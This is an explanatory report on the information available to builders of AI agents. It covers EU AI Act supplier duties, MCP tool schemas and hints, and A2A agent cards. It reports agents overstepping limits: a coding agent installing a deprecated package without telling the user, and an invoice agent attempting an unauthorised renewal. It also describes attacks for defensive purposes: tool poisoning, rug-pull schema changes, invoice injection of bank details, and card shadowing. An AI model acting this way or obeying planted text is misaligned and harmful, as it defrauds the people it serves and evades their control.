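The payment firm's classifier does little besides sort business documents, so it is hardly a general-purpose model. Its base model may be one, but the open-source exemption might well apply to it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that not every modification or fine-tuning of a general-purpose model creates a new one, so whoever fine-tuned the classifier did not automatically take on a model provider's duties. If someone who modifies a model does become its provider, the Code limits their transparency commitments to the modification. The firm would then learn about the last stage of training and the name of the base model, and would have to find the base model's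 documents itself.

### Written agreements for high-risk systems

Builders of high-risk systems have a stronger claim on their suppliers. The Act applies many of its strictest requirements to high-risk uses, which include selecting job applicants. The payment agent is probably not high-risk, but it would be if the firm adapted it to rank candidates for accounting jobs.

Article 25(4), in the amended version on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, covers anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system. The supplier and the builder must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the builder needs to comply with the Act. So the publisher of an accounting tool owes the firm nothing under Article 53, but could owe it information under Article 25(4) if the tool became part of the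 recruitment agent.

The exemption covers suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. It doesn't cover general-purpose models, so the developer of an open model who owes builders no documentation under Article 53 can still have obligations when someone builds the model into a high-risk system. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a narrow open model such as the classifier. The amended paragraph names AI models separately from components, but the exemption mentions only components "other than general-purpose AI models". The most natural reading is that narrow models count as components and remain exempt.

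*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives several examples of how these rules fit agents awkwardly. An agent may call a search engine or other web service that it selects while running. The service's operator may not know that its results feed a high-risk system, and the builder will struggle to get a written agreement. Even if the service is free to use, it isn't necessarily open source, so the exemption doesn't clearly apply. Schnurr leaves open whether such services should be exempt. Until the Commission clarifies this, a cautious builder could restrict the agent to a fixed list of services whose operators have signed agreements, though this would make the agent less useful.

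Intermediaries cause a similar difficulty. A builder that rents a model through a cloud company has a contract with that company but may have none with the model's developer. If the builder uses a ready-made assistant, its supplier may also lack full information about the model inside. Schnurr also points out that several agents working together can behave in ways that nobody would predict from each model alone. Even with a complete set of agreements, the builder would still need to test the combination.

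Article 25(2) contains the wording a security reader would like to see in Article 53. It applies when a company becomes the provider of an existing AI system by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Since a July 2026 amendment, the help the original provider owes the new one expressly includes, where relevant, "known limitations and failure modes", technical documentation and targeted access for testing.

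This duty applies to AI systems, so it does not cover suppliers of bare models. The original provider of a system can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers of general office agents will probably add that restriction to their terms.

### The argument over information gaps

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, argue that even together, these provisions don't give builders enough information. The group, which includes staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, broke the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for a company that builds a recruitment system on someone else's language model.

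The builder can answer some of the questions alone. For example, it can find out which details of a CV influence a candidate's score by removing them one at a time and comparing the results. For other questions, it depends on the supplier. One is whether the builder can see the whole computation behind a score, including the steps that third-party components perform. Another is whether the builder has identified faults in other companies' systems that could cause errors in its own, such as a model update that changes the scores.

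The builder must show that the recruitment system conforms to the Act, but the model's developer holds part of the evidence. Under the Act, the authorities get the detailed documentation and the builder gets only a general description, a division the Code largely keeps. Written agreements could give builders the missing evidence, but developers of leading models have the expertise and bargaining power, and a small customer may have to accept standard terms. The AI Office can publish voluntary model terms, though Punzi and colleagues report that it has not yet done so. In the meantime, builders can borrow from the model clauses for public purchasers of AI or the sample clauses of the Society for Computers and Law.

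The Form supports Punzi and colleagues' main argument, but two details need correcting. They describe the builders' information as a strict subset of what the authorities receive, but the Form's entries on integration, hardware and software are for builders only. They also say the Code encourages developers to record known limitations, but the Form has no row for these, so the gap there is wider than they suggest. They work from the 2024 text of the Act, which predates the new wording in Article 25(2). Their study is a legal analysis with a worked example and doesn't measure how often developers refuse requests, so the size of the gap in practice remains unknown.

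There is a serious case for limiting disclosure. Developers spend heavily on their training methods and data, and a customer may also be a competitor. Schnurr warns that suppliers who find the duties uncertain or excessive may stop offering their products to builders of high-risk systems. Society would lose most in fields such as medicine, where those systems could do much good. He also fears that suppliers of ordinary digital services would have to meet high-risk requirements merely because one customer is in a high-risk field. Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported the series in which his paper appeared, and both have an interest in how much suppliers must disclose, although he is solely responsible for the paper's content. He accepts that builders of high-risk systems need information and assistance from suppliers, and favours flexible guidance tested on concrete cases.

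Trade secrets justify withholding some rows much better than others. A full account of the training process could help a rival build a similar model, but a failure rate on a described test would help very little, and Anthropic already covers prompt injection in its published system cards. Giving the details to authorities such as the AI Office protects secrets and supports enforcement. However, the payment firm configures the agent, and it needs the failure rate to decide, for example, whether a member of staff should check every change of bank details.

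### Enforcement so far

The duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. These fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

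The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One dealt with safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed training summary or taken part in informal talks with the Office. By this account, neither set focused on what developers give to builders. But in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a December 2026 article, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, infers from the requests that the Office expects providers to have drafted the necessary documentation by now.

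Builders can raise the subject with the Office themselves through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened just before the enforcement powers took effect. A builder can complain that a developer has failed to supply the required information, but must identify itself, give reasons and provide enough detail for the Commission to assess the claim. The Commission treats complaints as confidential, but a firm whose whole product depends on one developer may still hesitate to complain. The outcome is also uncertain, because a developer that has completed the Form but declined to share its attack results can point out that the Form didn't require them.

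*EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an AI Office official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information with the regulator, including through the mandatory training summary. A small customer has less leverage than the Commission, so it should try to get its most important requests into the contract before it signs.

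Agent builders' stronger rights under Article 25 will take effect later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable as well as the wording. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. A company building a recruitment agent today can ask its suppliers for the agreements described in Article 25(4), but it has to rely on negotiation until the rules apply.

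### State laws in the United States

American state laws on frontier models mostly serve regulators and the public. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a report with each new model that includes its intended uses and restrictions on its use. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Neither law gives a company that builds agents a right to request documentation from the developer. California's AB 2013 also requires developers to publish information about training data.

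Builders can still use the information these laws make public. A summary of risk assessments under SB 53 may include test results that the EU's Form does not require. But those assessments cover dangers such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model could do well on them and still follow instructions that a fraudster put in an invoice.

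## Tool schemas: what they declare and what they leave out

Article 53 does not require the publisher of the accounting tool to give the payment firm any documentation, but the firm still receives the tool's schema. An MCP server, the program through which a publisher offers its tools, sends each tool's schema before an agent can use the tool. The schema leaves out most of what the firm needs to judge how much damage a wrong call could do, and an attacker can use its text to steer the model.

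### A tool call, step by step

The current specification came out on 28 July 2026, when Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main development kits. In the protocol's terms, the client is the part of the firm's harness that talks to the server. A call proceeds as follows:

1. The client asks the server for its tools. The server returns a list of definitions and may state how long the client can keep it.
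2. The harness puts the tools' names, descriptions and input schemas into the model's input, next to the firm's instructions and the invoice.
3. The model selects a tool and produces arguments for it, such as an invoice number and an amount.
4. The client can check the arguments against the schema. It should show them to the user, ask for confirmation if the operation is sensitive, and then send the call.
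5. The server validates the arguments, checks the caller's access, acts, and returns a result or an error.
6. The client should check the result before the harness adds it to the model's input.

The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. It only recommends that clients show a call's arguments, ask for confirmation, check the result and let a person refuse the call. A payment agent that never asks anyone for approval can therefore conform to the protocol. The required checks happen inside the server, where the firm may be unable to confirm them.

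### The payment tool's definition

The accounting server might offer this tool, which drafts a payment for a member of staff to approve:

```json
{
  "name": "propose_payment",
  "title": "Propose a supplier payment",
  "description": "Creates a draft payment to a supplier on file. Staff must approve the draft before the bank pays it.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
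      "invoice_id": { "type": "string" },
      "supplier_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_cents": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 1,
        "maximum": 1000000,
        "description": "Amount in euro cents"
      }
    },
    "required": ["invoice_id", "supplier_id", "amount_cents"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
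      "draft_id": { "type": "string" },
      "status": { "type": "string", "enum": ["awaiting_approval"] }
    },
    "required": ["draft_id", "status"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "idempotentHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The `name` identifies a tool within one server. Two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, so a harness that connects to both should add a prefix to tell them apart. The `title` is for display to people, while the model relies on the `description`. The text a person sees in an approval window may therefore differ from the text that led the model to make the call.

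The `inputSchema` lists three parameters and requires all of them. It caps each draft at €10,000, and its last line forbids unlisted arguments, which the schema would otherwise accept. These rules govern only the form of a call, so a call still passes if the model misreads €900 as €9,000.

A server that provides an `outputSchema` must return results that fit it. Narrower output is better for security. An attacker can't put instructions in `status`, which can hold only one fixed value, but could put them in `draft_id`, which can hold any text. Error messages carry the same risk because they are free text, and the specification recommends that clients pass a tool's errors to the model so that it can correct the call.

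Publishers seldom get the format of a tool schema wrong. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools on 195 working servers drawn at random from the official MCP registry. It found no fatal schema errors, and all but seven tools had a description. A security reviewer will therefore learn more from checking whether a schema's contents are true than from checking its format.

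### How far a client may trust the hints

The four annotations at the end of the definition describe a tool's behaviour. They became part of the protocol in March 2025, and all are optional.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value to assume if absent | Reason for the payment tool's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | False: it creates a draft |
| `destructiveHint` | It may delete or overwrite something | True | False: it only adds a draft |
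| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | False: a second call creates a second draft |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties | True | False: it works on the firm's own accounts |

A client might skip the confirmation step for a tool annotated as read-only and show a warning before running one annotated as destructive. However, the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol's maintainers explain that a server can claim a tool is read-only and delete files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When they first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every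 annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

That leaves open what makes a server trusted. According to the maintainers, most clients trust any server that someone has installed. The payment firm could be stricter by always acting on hints that make a tool look more dangerous, but acting on reassuring hints only after checking them. A false warning would lead to an unnecessary confirmation, whereas a false reassurance could remove the only confirmation step. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) studied 1,000 code repositories and found that about 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation step on the server.

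Those tools are also hard to find. Two people checked 40 of the repositories by hand and identified 319 destructive tools, of which the study's own software had flagged only 54. A firm that scans a server automatically and finds nothing destructive should still read the list of tools.

Many publishers leave the hints out. In the random sample, 58.8% of tools had no annotations, and every server that offered tools annotated either all of them or none. Even when the hints are present, the publisher may not have chosen them deliberately. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) recorded the hints on 98,291 tools that remote servers in the official registry offered in July 2026. Servers marked 52.8% of these tools as read-only and also set the destructive hint, which has no meaning for a read-only tool. Excluding one large publisher lowers the share to 26.0%. Software probably filled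 in the fields by default.

Honest publishers can also disagree about what a hint means. Suppose the accounting server sends each supplier's name to a company that checks sanctions lists. The publisher might still set `openWorldHint` to false because the tool works on the firm's own accounts. The maintainers acknowledge that "external" can mean anything beyond the local machine or anything beyond the corporate network.

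### The description as a route for attack

When a model chooses a tool, it has only the tool's definition, whereas a programmer misled by an ordinary program's documentation can look at the code. A malicious or careless description is therefore a security defect in the product, much like a flaw in its code.

Tool poisoning is a form of prompt injection in which the attacker puts instructions in a tool's definition. It can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool, because the model reads every definition on the list. For example, the description of a currency converter could lead the model to change the supplier in a call to `propose_payment`. The log would show a normal call to an approved tool and nothing about the converter.

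Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured how often models fall for this. They took 45 live MCP servers with 353 real tools and used language models to write poisoned definitions, which they then checked by hand. For each test, they placed one poisoned definition among the server's genuine ones, gave the model a harmless request and recorded the tool call it produced. The attacks were of three kinds:

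- A tool that appears to answer the user's request diverts the model to a more powerful tool.
- A tool that appears to be a background process sets a rule that diverts the model during some other task.
- A tool sets a rule that changes the arguments of a legitimate call, as in the currency converter example.

An attack counted as successful if the model tried to carry out the malicious action through one of the legitimate tools. Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded in an average of 36.5% of valid outputs. The highest success rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never recognised the attack and refused, and the highest refusal rate, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was below 3%.

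All of these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the firm's hosted model would behave. The test also ended once the model requested a tool call, and a client that showed the changed arguments to an alert clerk would have blocked some of the attacks. One result may still apply to newer models. When Wang and colleagues put attack texts written for tool replies into tool descriptions, almost none worked, apparently because the texts did not specify when the model should act. A developer's test of injections hidden in documents therefore does not show how well its model resists poisoned definitions, and the firm should ask about each separately.

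A reviewer has to read the whole definition. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that attackers can also poison the descriptions of individual parameters inside the input schema, which affects the values the model fills in. In `propose_payment`, for example, the short note on `amount_cents` is part of the model's input.

### Descriptions that are merely wrong

A publisher can also mislead the model by accident, for instance by changing the code and forgetting the description. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, give a formal definition of such mismatches. Let Φ stand for what a tool does and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings. A tool's description is inconsistent with its code if

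Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual), or Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed).

The first condition requires the claimed function to match the actual one exactly, so claiming either too much or too little violates it. The second requires the publisher to list every actual effect, but allows it to list effects that do not occur. This suits security readers, because extra warnings do them little harm.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that also saves the city the user asked about and reports the query to an analytics service. A functional test would not expose these undeclared effects, because the forecast is correct. Shi and colleagues divide such effects into heavy resource use, lasting changes to the system and data leaks.

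The paper's checker for mismatches collects the code behind a tool and prompts a language model twice. One prompt asks whether the description matches the code and the other asks the model to look for inconsistencies, because its answer can depend on how the question is worded. If the answers conflict, a third prompt decides. The checker judged 9.93% of 19,200 tools, from 2,214 servers, to be inconsistent. Most of the mismatches concerned what the tool does, particularly descriptions that claimed more than the code delivers, so the figure is not the share of tools with hidden side effects. It also depends on a model's judgement. The method needs the source code, so the firm cannot repeat the check if the accounting tool runs on its publisher's servers and the code is private.

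Models choose between tools partly by their descriptions, so overclaiming can affect which tool gets used. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reviewed 10,831 MCP servers and found that following its standard for good descriptions raised the probability that a model would select a server over equivalent ones by up to 260%. The standard rewards accuracy, but a dishonest publisher can write an equally fluent description. A firm that connects two tools that can both handle payments should therefore set in the harness which one to use.

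Researchers disagree on whether tool descriptions should contain security advice. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) proposes adding it to defend against flaws that let untrusted input reach a dangerous operation. It collected 53 vulnerabilities across 45 servers. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) counts policy text in descriptions among developers' mistakes. Its hardened servers instead use lists of permitted values, checks on sensitive parameters and logs of each call's arguments.

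The second approach is safer for a payment tool, because the server's checks hold whatever the model does. The description can still include facts such as "creates a draft payment to a supplier on file", which help the model choose correctly. But if honest publishers avoid giving the model orders, a reviewer can treat any order in a description as a reason to reject the tool.

### What the publisher should add

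Even an accurate definition of `propose_payment` leaves out a lot. It caps each draft at €10,000, but a manipulated agent could create a hundred drafts, and the schema has no field for a daily limit. The table lists what else a publisher should disclose, with invented entries for this tool.

| Disclosure | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Creates a draft in the accounts, emails the approver and keeps a log of the call for 90 days. |
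| Credentials and scopes | Uses a token that the customer issues. Needs permission to read suppliers and create drafts. Does not need permission to approve payments or edit supplier records. |
| Data sent elsewhere | Sends the supplier's name and country to a named sanctions-screening company. Sends nothing else to third parties. |
| Reversibility | Staff can delete a draft until they approve it. The tool cannot recall a payment once the bank has made it. |
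| Spending and rate limits | €10,000 per draft, €50,000 per day and 20 calls per hour. The server enforces all three. |
| Error behaviour | After a timeout, the draft may or may not exist. Look up the invoice before calling again, because a second call creates a second draft. |
| Maintenance and changes | The publisher supports this version until December 2027, gives 30 days' notice of changes to the definition, and names a contact for reporting flaws. |

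The firm can issue a token with exactly the permissions listed in the credentials entry. If the tool then fails because it cannot edit supplier records, the firm learns that the disclosure was wrong, and no bank details have changed.

Error behaviour directly affects payments. An agent that receives no reply may retry the call, and the supplier could then be owed two payments. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* notes that a server may detect duplicate calls internally but have no annotation to indicate this, in which case the harness cannot use the protection.

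The maintenance entry addresses a common problem, which is that coding agents install or suggest abandoned servers. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports on Glow Labs' research into sessions where this happened. In 98% of them, the agent apparently took the package's name from the model's training data. The abandoned packages Glow Labs counted have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a warning that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user. A notice helps only if something acts on it, so the harness should check the support date and block expired versions.

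A publisher can put these disclosures on an ordinary web page, or in the definition's `_meta` field, which accepts custom entries. The maintainers recommend `_meta` for trying out new metadata, but warn that standard clients will not read entries they don't recognise. The few facts the model needs, such as what to do after a timeout, belong in the description.

Even with this information, the firm still has to decide what its agent may do with the tool, because the tool's publisher cannot document what the firm has authorised. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices an expiring subscription to document-signing software and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the rules, but nobody has authorised the agent to sign a new contract.

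### A new parameter in version 2

The firm approves `propose_payment` and uses it for three months. The publisher then releases a second version whose definition differs in one place:

```diff
       "supplier_id": { "type": "string" },
+      "bank_account": {
+        "type": "string",
+        "description": "Account to pay, if different from the one on file"
+      },
```

The publisher may have a good reason for adding the parameter, since some suppliers use several accounts. Because the parameter is optional, all the firm's existing calls still work and its tests still pass. The description, the €10,000 cap and the four hints are unchanged. But the tool can now draft payments to any account, not only those on file.

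This matters because of the fraudster who hid new bank details in white text on an invoice. Under version 1, the model might treat the text as genuine, but the tool has no field for the account number. Under version 2, the model can enter the number, and the clerk who approves the draft will see a familiar supplier and the correct amount.

To catch the change, the firm's harness can keep a copy of the approved definition and compare it with every list it fetches. It first puts the fields in a standard order so that a rearrangement isn't flagged as a change. A hash would show that the definition had changed, but the reviewer needs the saved copy to see how. Besides new parameters, the reviewer should look for higher maximums, longer lists of permitted values, altered hints, any change of wording, and the loss of the line that forbids extra arguments.

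The harness can withhold the tool until someone has reviewed the change. It could also keep showing the model the old definition and reject any call that contains a bank account, so that invoices could still be processed. OpenAI likewise advises companies to treat schema changes as relevant to security and to block new actions until the responsible person has reviewed them, for example when an update gives a read-only connector the ability to write.

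The firm should not expect its client to check for changed tool definitions by default. *ETDI* (2025) describes the "rug pull", in which a provider gets approval for a harmless tool and then alters it, and reports that clients typically do not check a definition again after approval. *MCP-38* (2026) found nine months later that clients still did not alert users to changes. The protocol encourages but does not require servers to send a notification when their tool lists change, and a malicious provider would have no reason to send one.

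The official registry does not record versions of tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) therefore could track only descriptions, package names and network addresses when it compared 37,160 pairs of successive versions from 8,900 servers. A firm's saved copy of the tool definitions may be the only evidence of what it approved.

The comparison also has to use a login with the same permissions as the agent's. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that a server's tool list no longer varies between connections. The list may still vary with the caller's permissions, so a reviewer with a restricted test account could see fewer tools than the agent does.

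### The same schema with different code

If the comparison finds no difference, the server has sent the same definition as before, but the code that carries out the call is separate and could still have changed. A publisher, or someone who has broken into its systems, could make `propose_payment` copy every invoice to an outside address without changing the schema.

Such changes also happen without any attack. *ProbeID* (2026) recorded how tools on 16 MCP servers answered a set of calls, then repeated the same calls for up to 77 days. Seven tools began to behave differently, although every server kept reporting the same version number. The study also tested a gate that checks a tool's answers against the recorded ones before the agent relies on it. In a simulated rug pull across 16 tasks, the gate cut the share of calls returning corrupted values from 6.3% to 1.7%. It was less effective on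 the seven real changes, rejecting three and accepting four. For three of the four it accepted, the researchers had recorded only one test call, so a firm using this method should record several for each tool.

Running the server on its own machines gives the firm more control, but fixing the version number may not keep the server's code from changing. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server that the security company Corelight had configured to run one exact release. Over five weeks, it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, the third-party packages it relies on. The launcher fetched these packages again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment, and 23 of the 69 changed version, including the cryptography library. Corelight reviewed 35 servers and found that the recommended installation methods for 23 of them could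 bring in new code in this way.

Corelight then froze five servers by installing each one once from a list of exact package versions and starting it directly. None of the packages changed over two weeks and 457 starts. Frozen code misses security fixes, however, so somebody has to review the list and update it deliberately. When the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day.

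If the publisher hosts the accounting server, the firm cannot freeze the schema or the code. It can send test calls to a dummy set of accounts, but a malicious server could detect the dummy accounts and operate normally during the test. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which here means at the bank. If the bank pays only accounts on a list that neither the agent nor the accounting tool can edit, a payment to the fraudster's account will fail even if the firm has missed a change in the schema or the code.

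## Agent cards: describing a whole agent

The payment firm can learn different things about the logistics company's agent from each kind of agent card. If the agent uses the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, the firm will get an A2A Agent Card, the file that other software reads. The answers to the most important security questions belong in the broader document for people, which few developers publish.

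### The A2A Agent Card, field by field

Version 1.0 of the protocol became final in March 2026. An agent's server normally publishes the card on its own domain, at the fixed path `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The builder's guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) advises making the card public and requiring a login only for calls to the agent, because new callers cannot discover a card they must log in to read.

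The table shows how the logistics company might fill in the fields of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. It omits only the optional icon.

| Field | Required? | Invented entry | What the firm learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description` | Yes | "Delivery agent. Confirms whether an order has arrived." | The purpose, in the company's words |
| `provider` | No | The company's name and website | Who claims to run the agent |
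| `version` | Yes | 2.3.0 | A label that the company chooses |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Yes | One web address, protocol version 1.0 | Where to send requests |
| `capabilities` | Yes | No streaming; extended card available | Which optional protocol features work |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | Yes | JSON in both directions | Data formats |
| `skills` | Yes | `confirm_delivery`, with a description and tags | Tasks the agent is supposed to do |
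| `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` | No | An OAuth token with the scope `delivery.read` | How the firm logs in |
| `documentationUrl` | No | A support page | Where to read more |
| `signatures` | No | One signature | Whether the card is genuine, if the firm has the right key |

A card can be valid without naming the organisation behind the agent, since `provider` is optional.

The `skills` field, which looks the most informative, lists names, descriptions, tags and examples, but Ghumare points out that the protocol doesn't define what skills mean. `confirm_delivery` could mean that a driver scanned the parcel at the depot or that the customer signed for it. The firm would be wrong to pay an invoice based on a depot scan, so it has to ask the company which meaning applies.

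The security fields describe how a caller proves its identity to the agent, with a choice of five kinds of login. The scope `delivery.read` limits what the firm can request with its token. Readers can easily mistake this scope for a limit on the agent itself, which may still be able to edit every delivery record in the company's database.

An agent card has no field for the agent's model, tools or memory. The protocol treats the other agent as opaque so that companies can connect their agents without opening their systems to each other. The software company Storyteq warns readers of its documentation not to expect fields for tools, permissions or model selection in its cards. An agent may offer an extended card to callers who have logged in. The firm should fetch and save that version too, although the company providing the agent decides what to add to it.

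An attacker can also hide instructions in the card's descriptions and example prompts, as in a poisoned tool definition. The payment firm already knows which partner it wants to call and for what task, so its harness can take the address and login details from the card without passing the free text to the model.

### What a valid signature proves

Suppose a fraudster copies the logistics company's card, changes only the address, and gets the firm's software to use the copy. The firm would send its order numbers to the fraudster and could receive false delivery confirmations in return. Ghumare reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks calls this shadowing. An altered card could also drop a login requirement or advertise abilities that the agent lacks, according to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2.

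A signature ties the card's contents to a key, so verification fails if anyone changes the address. An encrypted connection protects a card only on its way to the caller, but a signature can still be checked after the card has been stored in a cache or a registry, provided the copy is complete. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed version with five fields, none of them for signatures, so a firm that receives one would have to fetch the original to verify the signature.

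According to the summary of the rules in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (2026), publishers may sign their cards, and callers should verify any signature they find. A fraudster can get round this check by deleting the signature, which makes the card look like any other unsigned card. To prevent this, the firm can record that the logistics company signs its cards and reject any unsigned card in that company's name. The firm also has to decide in advance which key to accept. The signature can include an address for fetching the key, so a forger could sign with their own key and supply their own address. The logistics company could prevent this by giving the firm the details of its key along with the contract.

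The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* describes signed cards as providing "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare argues more cautiously that signing protects the card's integrity, and that the caller must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. His account is the better guide for a buyer, since even a genuine card can contain errors. The signature also covers the address in `documentationUrl` but not the page itself, so the company can rewrite that page without invalidating the signature.

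### Why a model card cannot fill the gap

The logistics company might answer the firm's questions by sending the model card for the model inside its agent. That card would be the same for two very different agents built on that model. One looks up an order in a tracking database and returns a fixed status. The other also reads drivers' notes, edits delivery records and remembers earlier conversations. An instruction hidden in a driver's note would never reach the first agent, but it could cause the second to mark an order as delivered in the database and store the false status in memory, where it would affect later answers.

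Products on the market differ in the same way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, presented at a conference in June 2026) describes two agents that run on OpenAI's models. ChatGPT Agent works on websites through a browser on a hosted virtual computer, and it needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build agents that work mainly on customer records and internal databases. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but an agent triggered by a change in the data can run in the background without approval. A buyer could not infer either setup from documents about the models.

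Staufer and colleagues warn that documenting only the model may give buyers false assurance, and they want evaluations to cover the tools in use. The model's results still have some value. If a model often obeys hidden instructions in its developer's tests, an agent built on it starts out more vulnerable to them, and its builder needs tighter limits on what the tools can do.

### Rules an agent must obey

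There have been several attempts at a format for describing a whole agent. Urteaga proposed one called Agent Cards at the MICAI 2025 workshops. The Linux Foundation has a proposal for a common AI Card, but A2A 1.0 still defines its own card. Staufer and colleagues call the entries in their index "agent cards", and each entry records 45 facts about an agent.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file that sets out what one agent may do in one setting, whereas a descriptive card records what an agent is and can do. A Policy Card has ten sections, including the scope, the rules, the events to log, the thresholds that trigger a review and the procedure for changing the policy. Each rule names an actor, an action, the thing acted on and a condition, and it either allows the action, denies it or requires escalation to a person.

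One worked example is a bank's payment agent. Three of its rules run roughly as follows:

- **Allow** a payment of up to 2,000 to a payee the customer has paid before, if the risk score is below 0.70 and the identity, sanctions and device checks are clean.
- **Escalate** if the risk score is 0.70 or more, if a first payment to a new payee is 1,000 or more, or if other warning signs appear, such as a location mismatch.
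- **Deny** if the identity check has not passed, the payee is on a sanctions list, or there are signs of a mule account or tampering.

The format makes rules precise enough for readers to find gaps and overlaps. A payment of 5,000 to a known payee with clean checks matches none of the three rules. A payment of 500 with a location mismatch can match both the rule that allows it and the rule that escalates it. Mavračić prints only selected rules, so the complete card may settle both cases. However, the checks he lists for the accompanying validator cover matters such as format, dates and missing entries, and none tests for gaps or overlaps between rules. A firm using the format should have its harness refuse any action that no rule covers and apply the strictest rule when several match.

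Mavračić allows either the agent or a separate software gateway to enforce the card. The gateway is the safer choice for an agent that reads strangers' emails, because instructions hidden in an email do not affect the gateway's checks.

A caller learns most by reading a Policy Card with a descriptive card. Suppose the descriptive card shows that the logistics company's agent has a tool that can edit delivery records, and the Policy Card lists a rule against editing them. The firm then knows that its safety depends on how well the company enforces that rule, which the firm cannot observe from outside. If the agent has no such tool, the firm does not have to rely on that enforcement.

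### What agent developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* measures how much of this information a buyer could find. Staufer and colleagues narrowed 95 candidates to 30 agents that were publicly available, general-purpose and either widely used or from a prominent developer. They recorded 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, from public sources such as documentation, websites, papers and product demonstrations. Seven authors each filled in particular fields for all the agents, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. They did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and 23% replied, but only four of them offered substantive comments.

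The safety fields lacked public information much more often than the rest. The eight fields for each agent covered guardrails, isolation from other systems, risk and safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with 227 of all 1,350 entries (17%). Of the 30 agents, 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no information on third-party testing.

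Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper lists just two, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, so the distinction between an agent's card and a model's card is evidently not sharp. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields.

Agents for business workflows had the highest share of blank safety entries, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Developers of business agents tend to present safety as a matter of compliance certificates and data security. HubSpot, for example, names the company that tried to break into Breeze but gives no method or results. Even a well-earned certificate for data handling doesn't show a buyer how the agent responds to an instruction hidden in a customer record.

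A developer may have run a test even where the entry is blank. Staufer and colleagues write "none found" where they found no public information and "none" where they confirmed that something was absent. Agent cards would benefit from the same distinction. Some developers may share results privately with customers, so the index probably understates what a large buyer can get under contract, but it is a fair measure of what a small firm can find out before it signs a contract.

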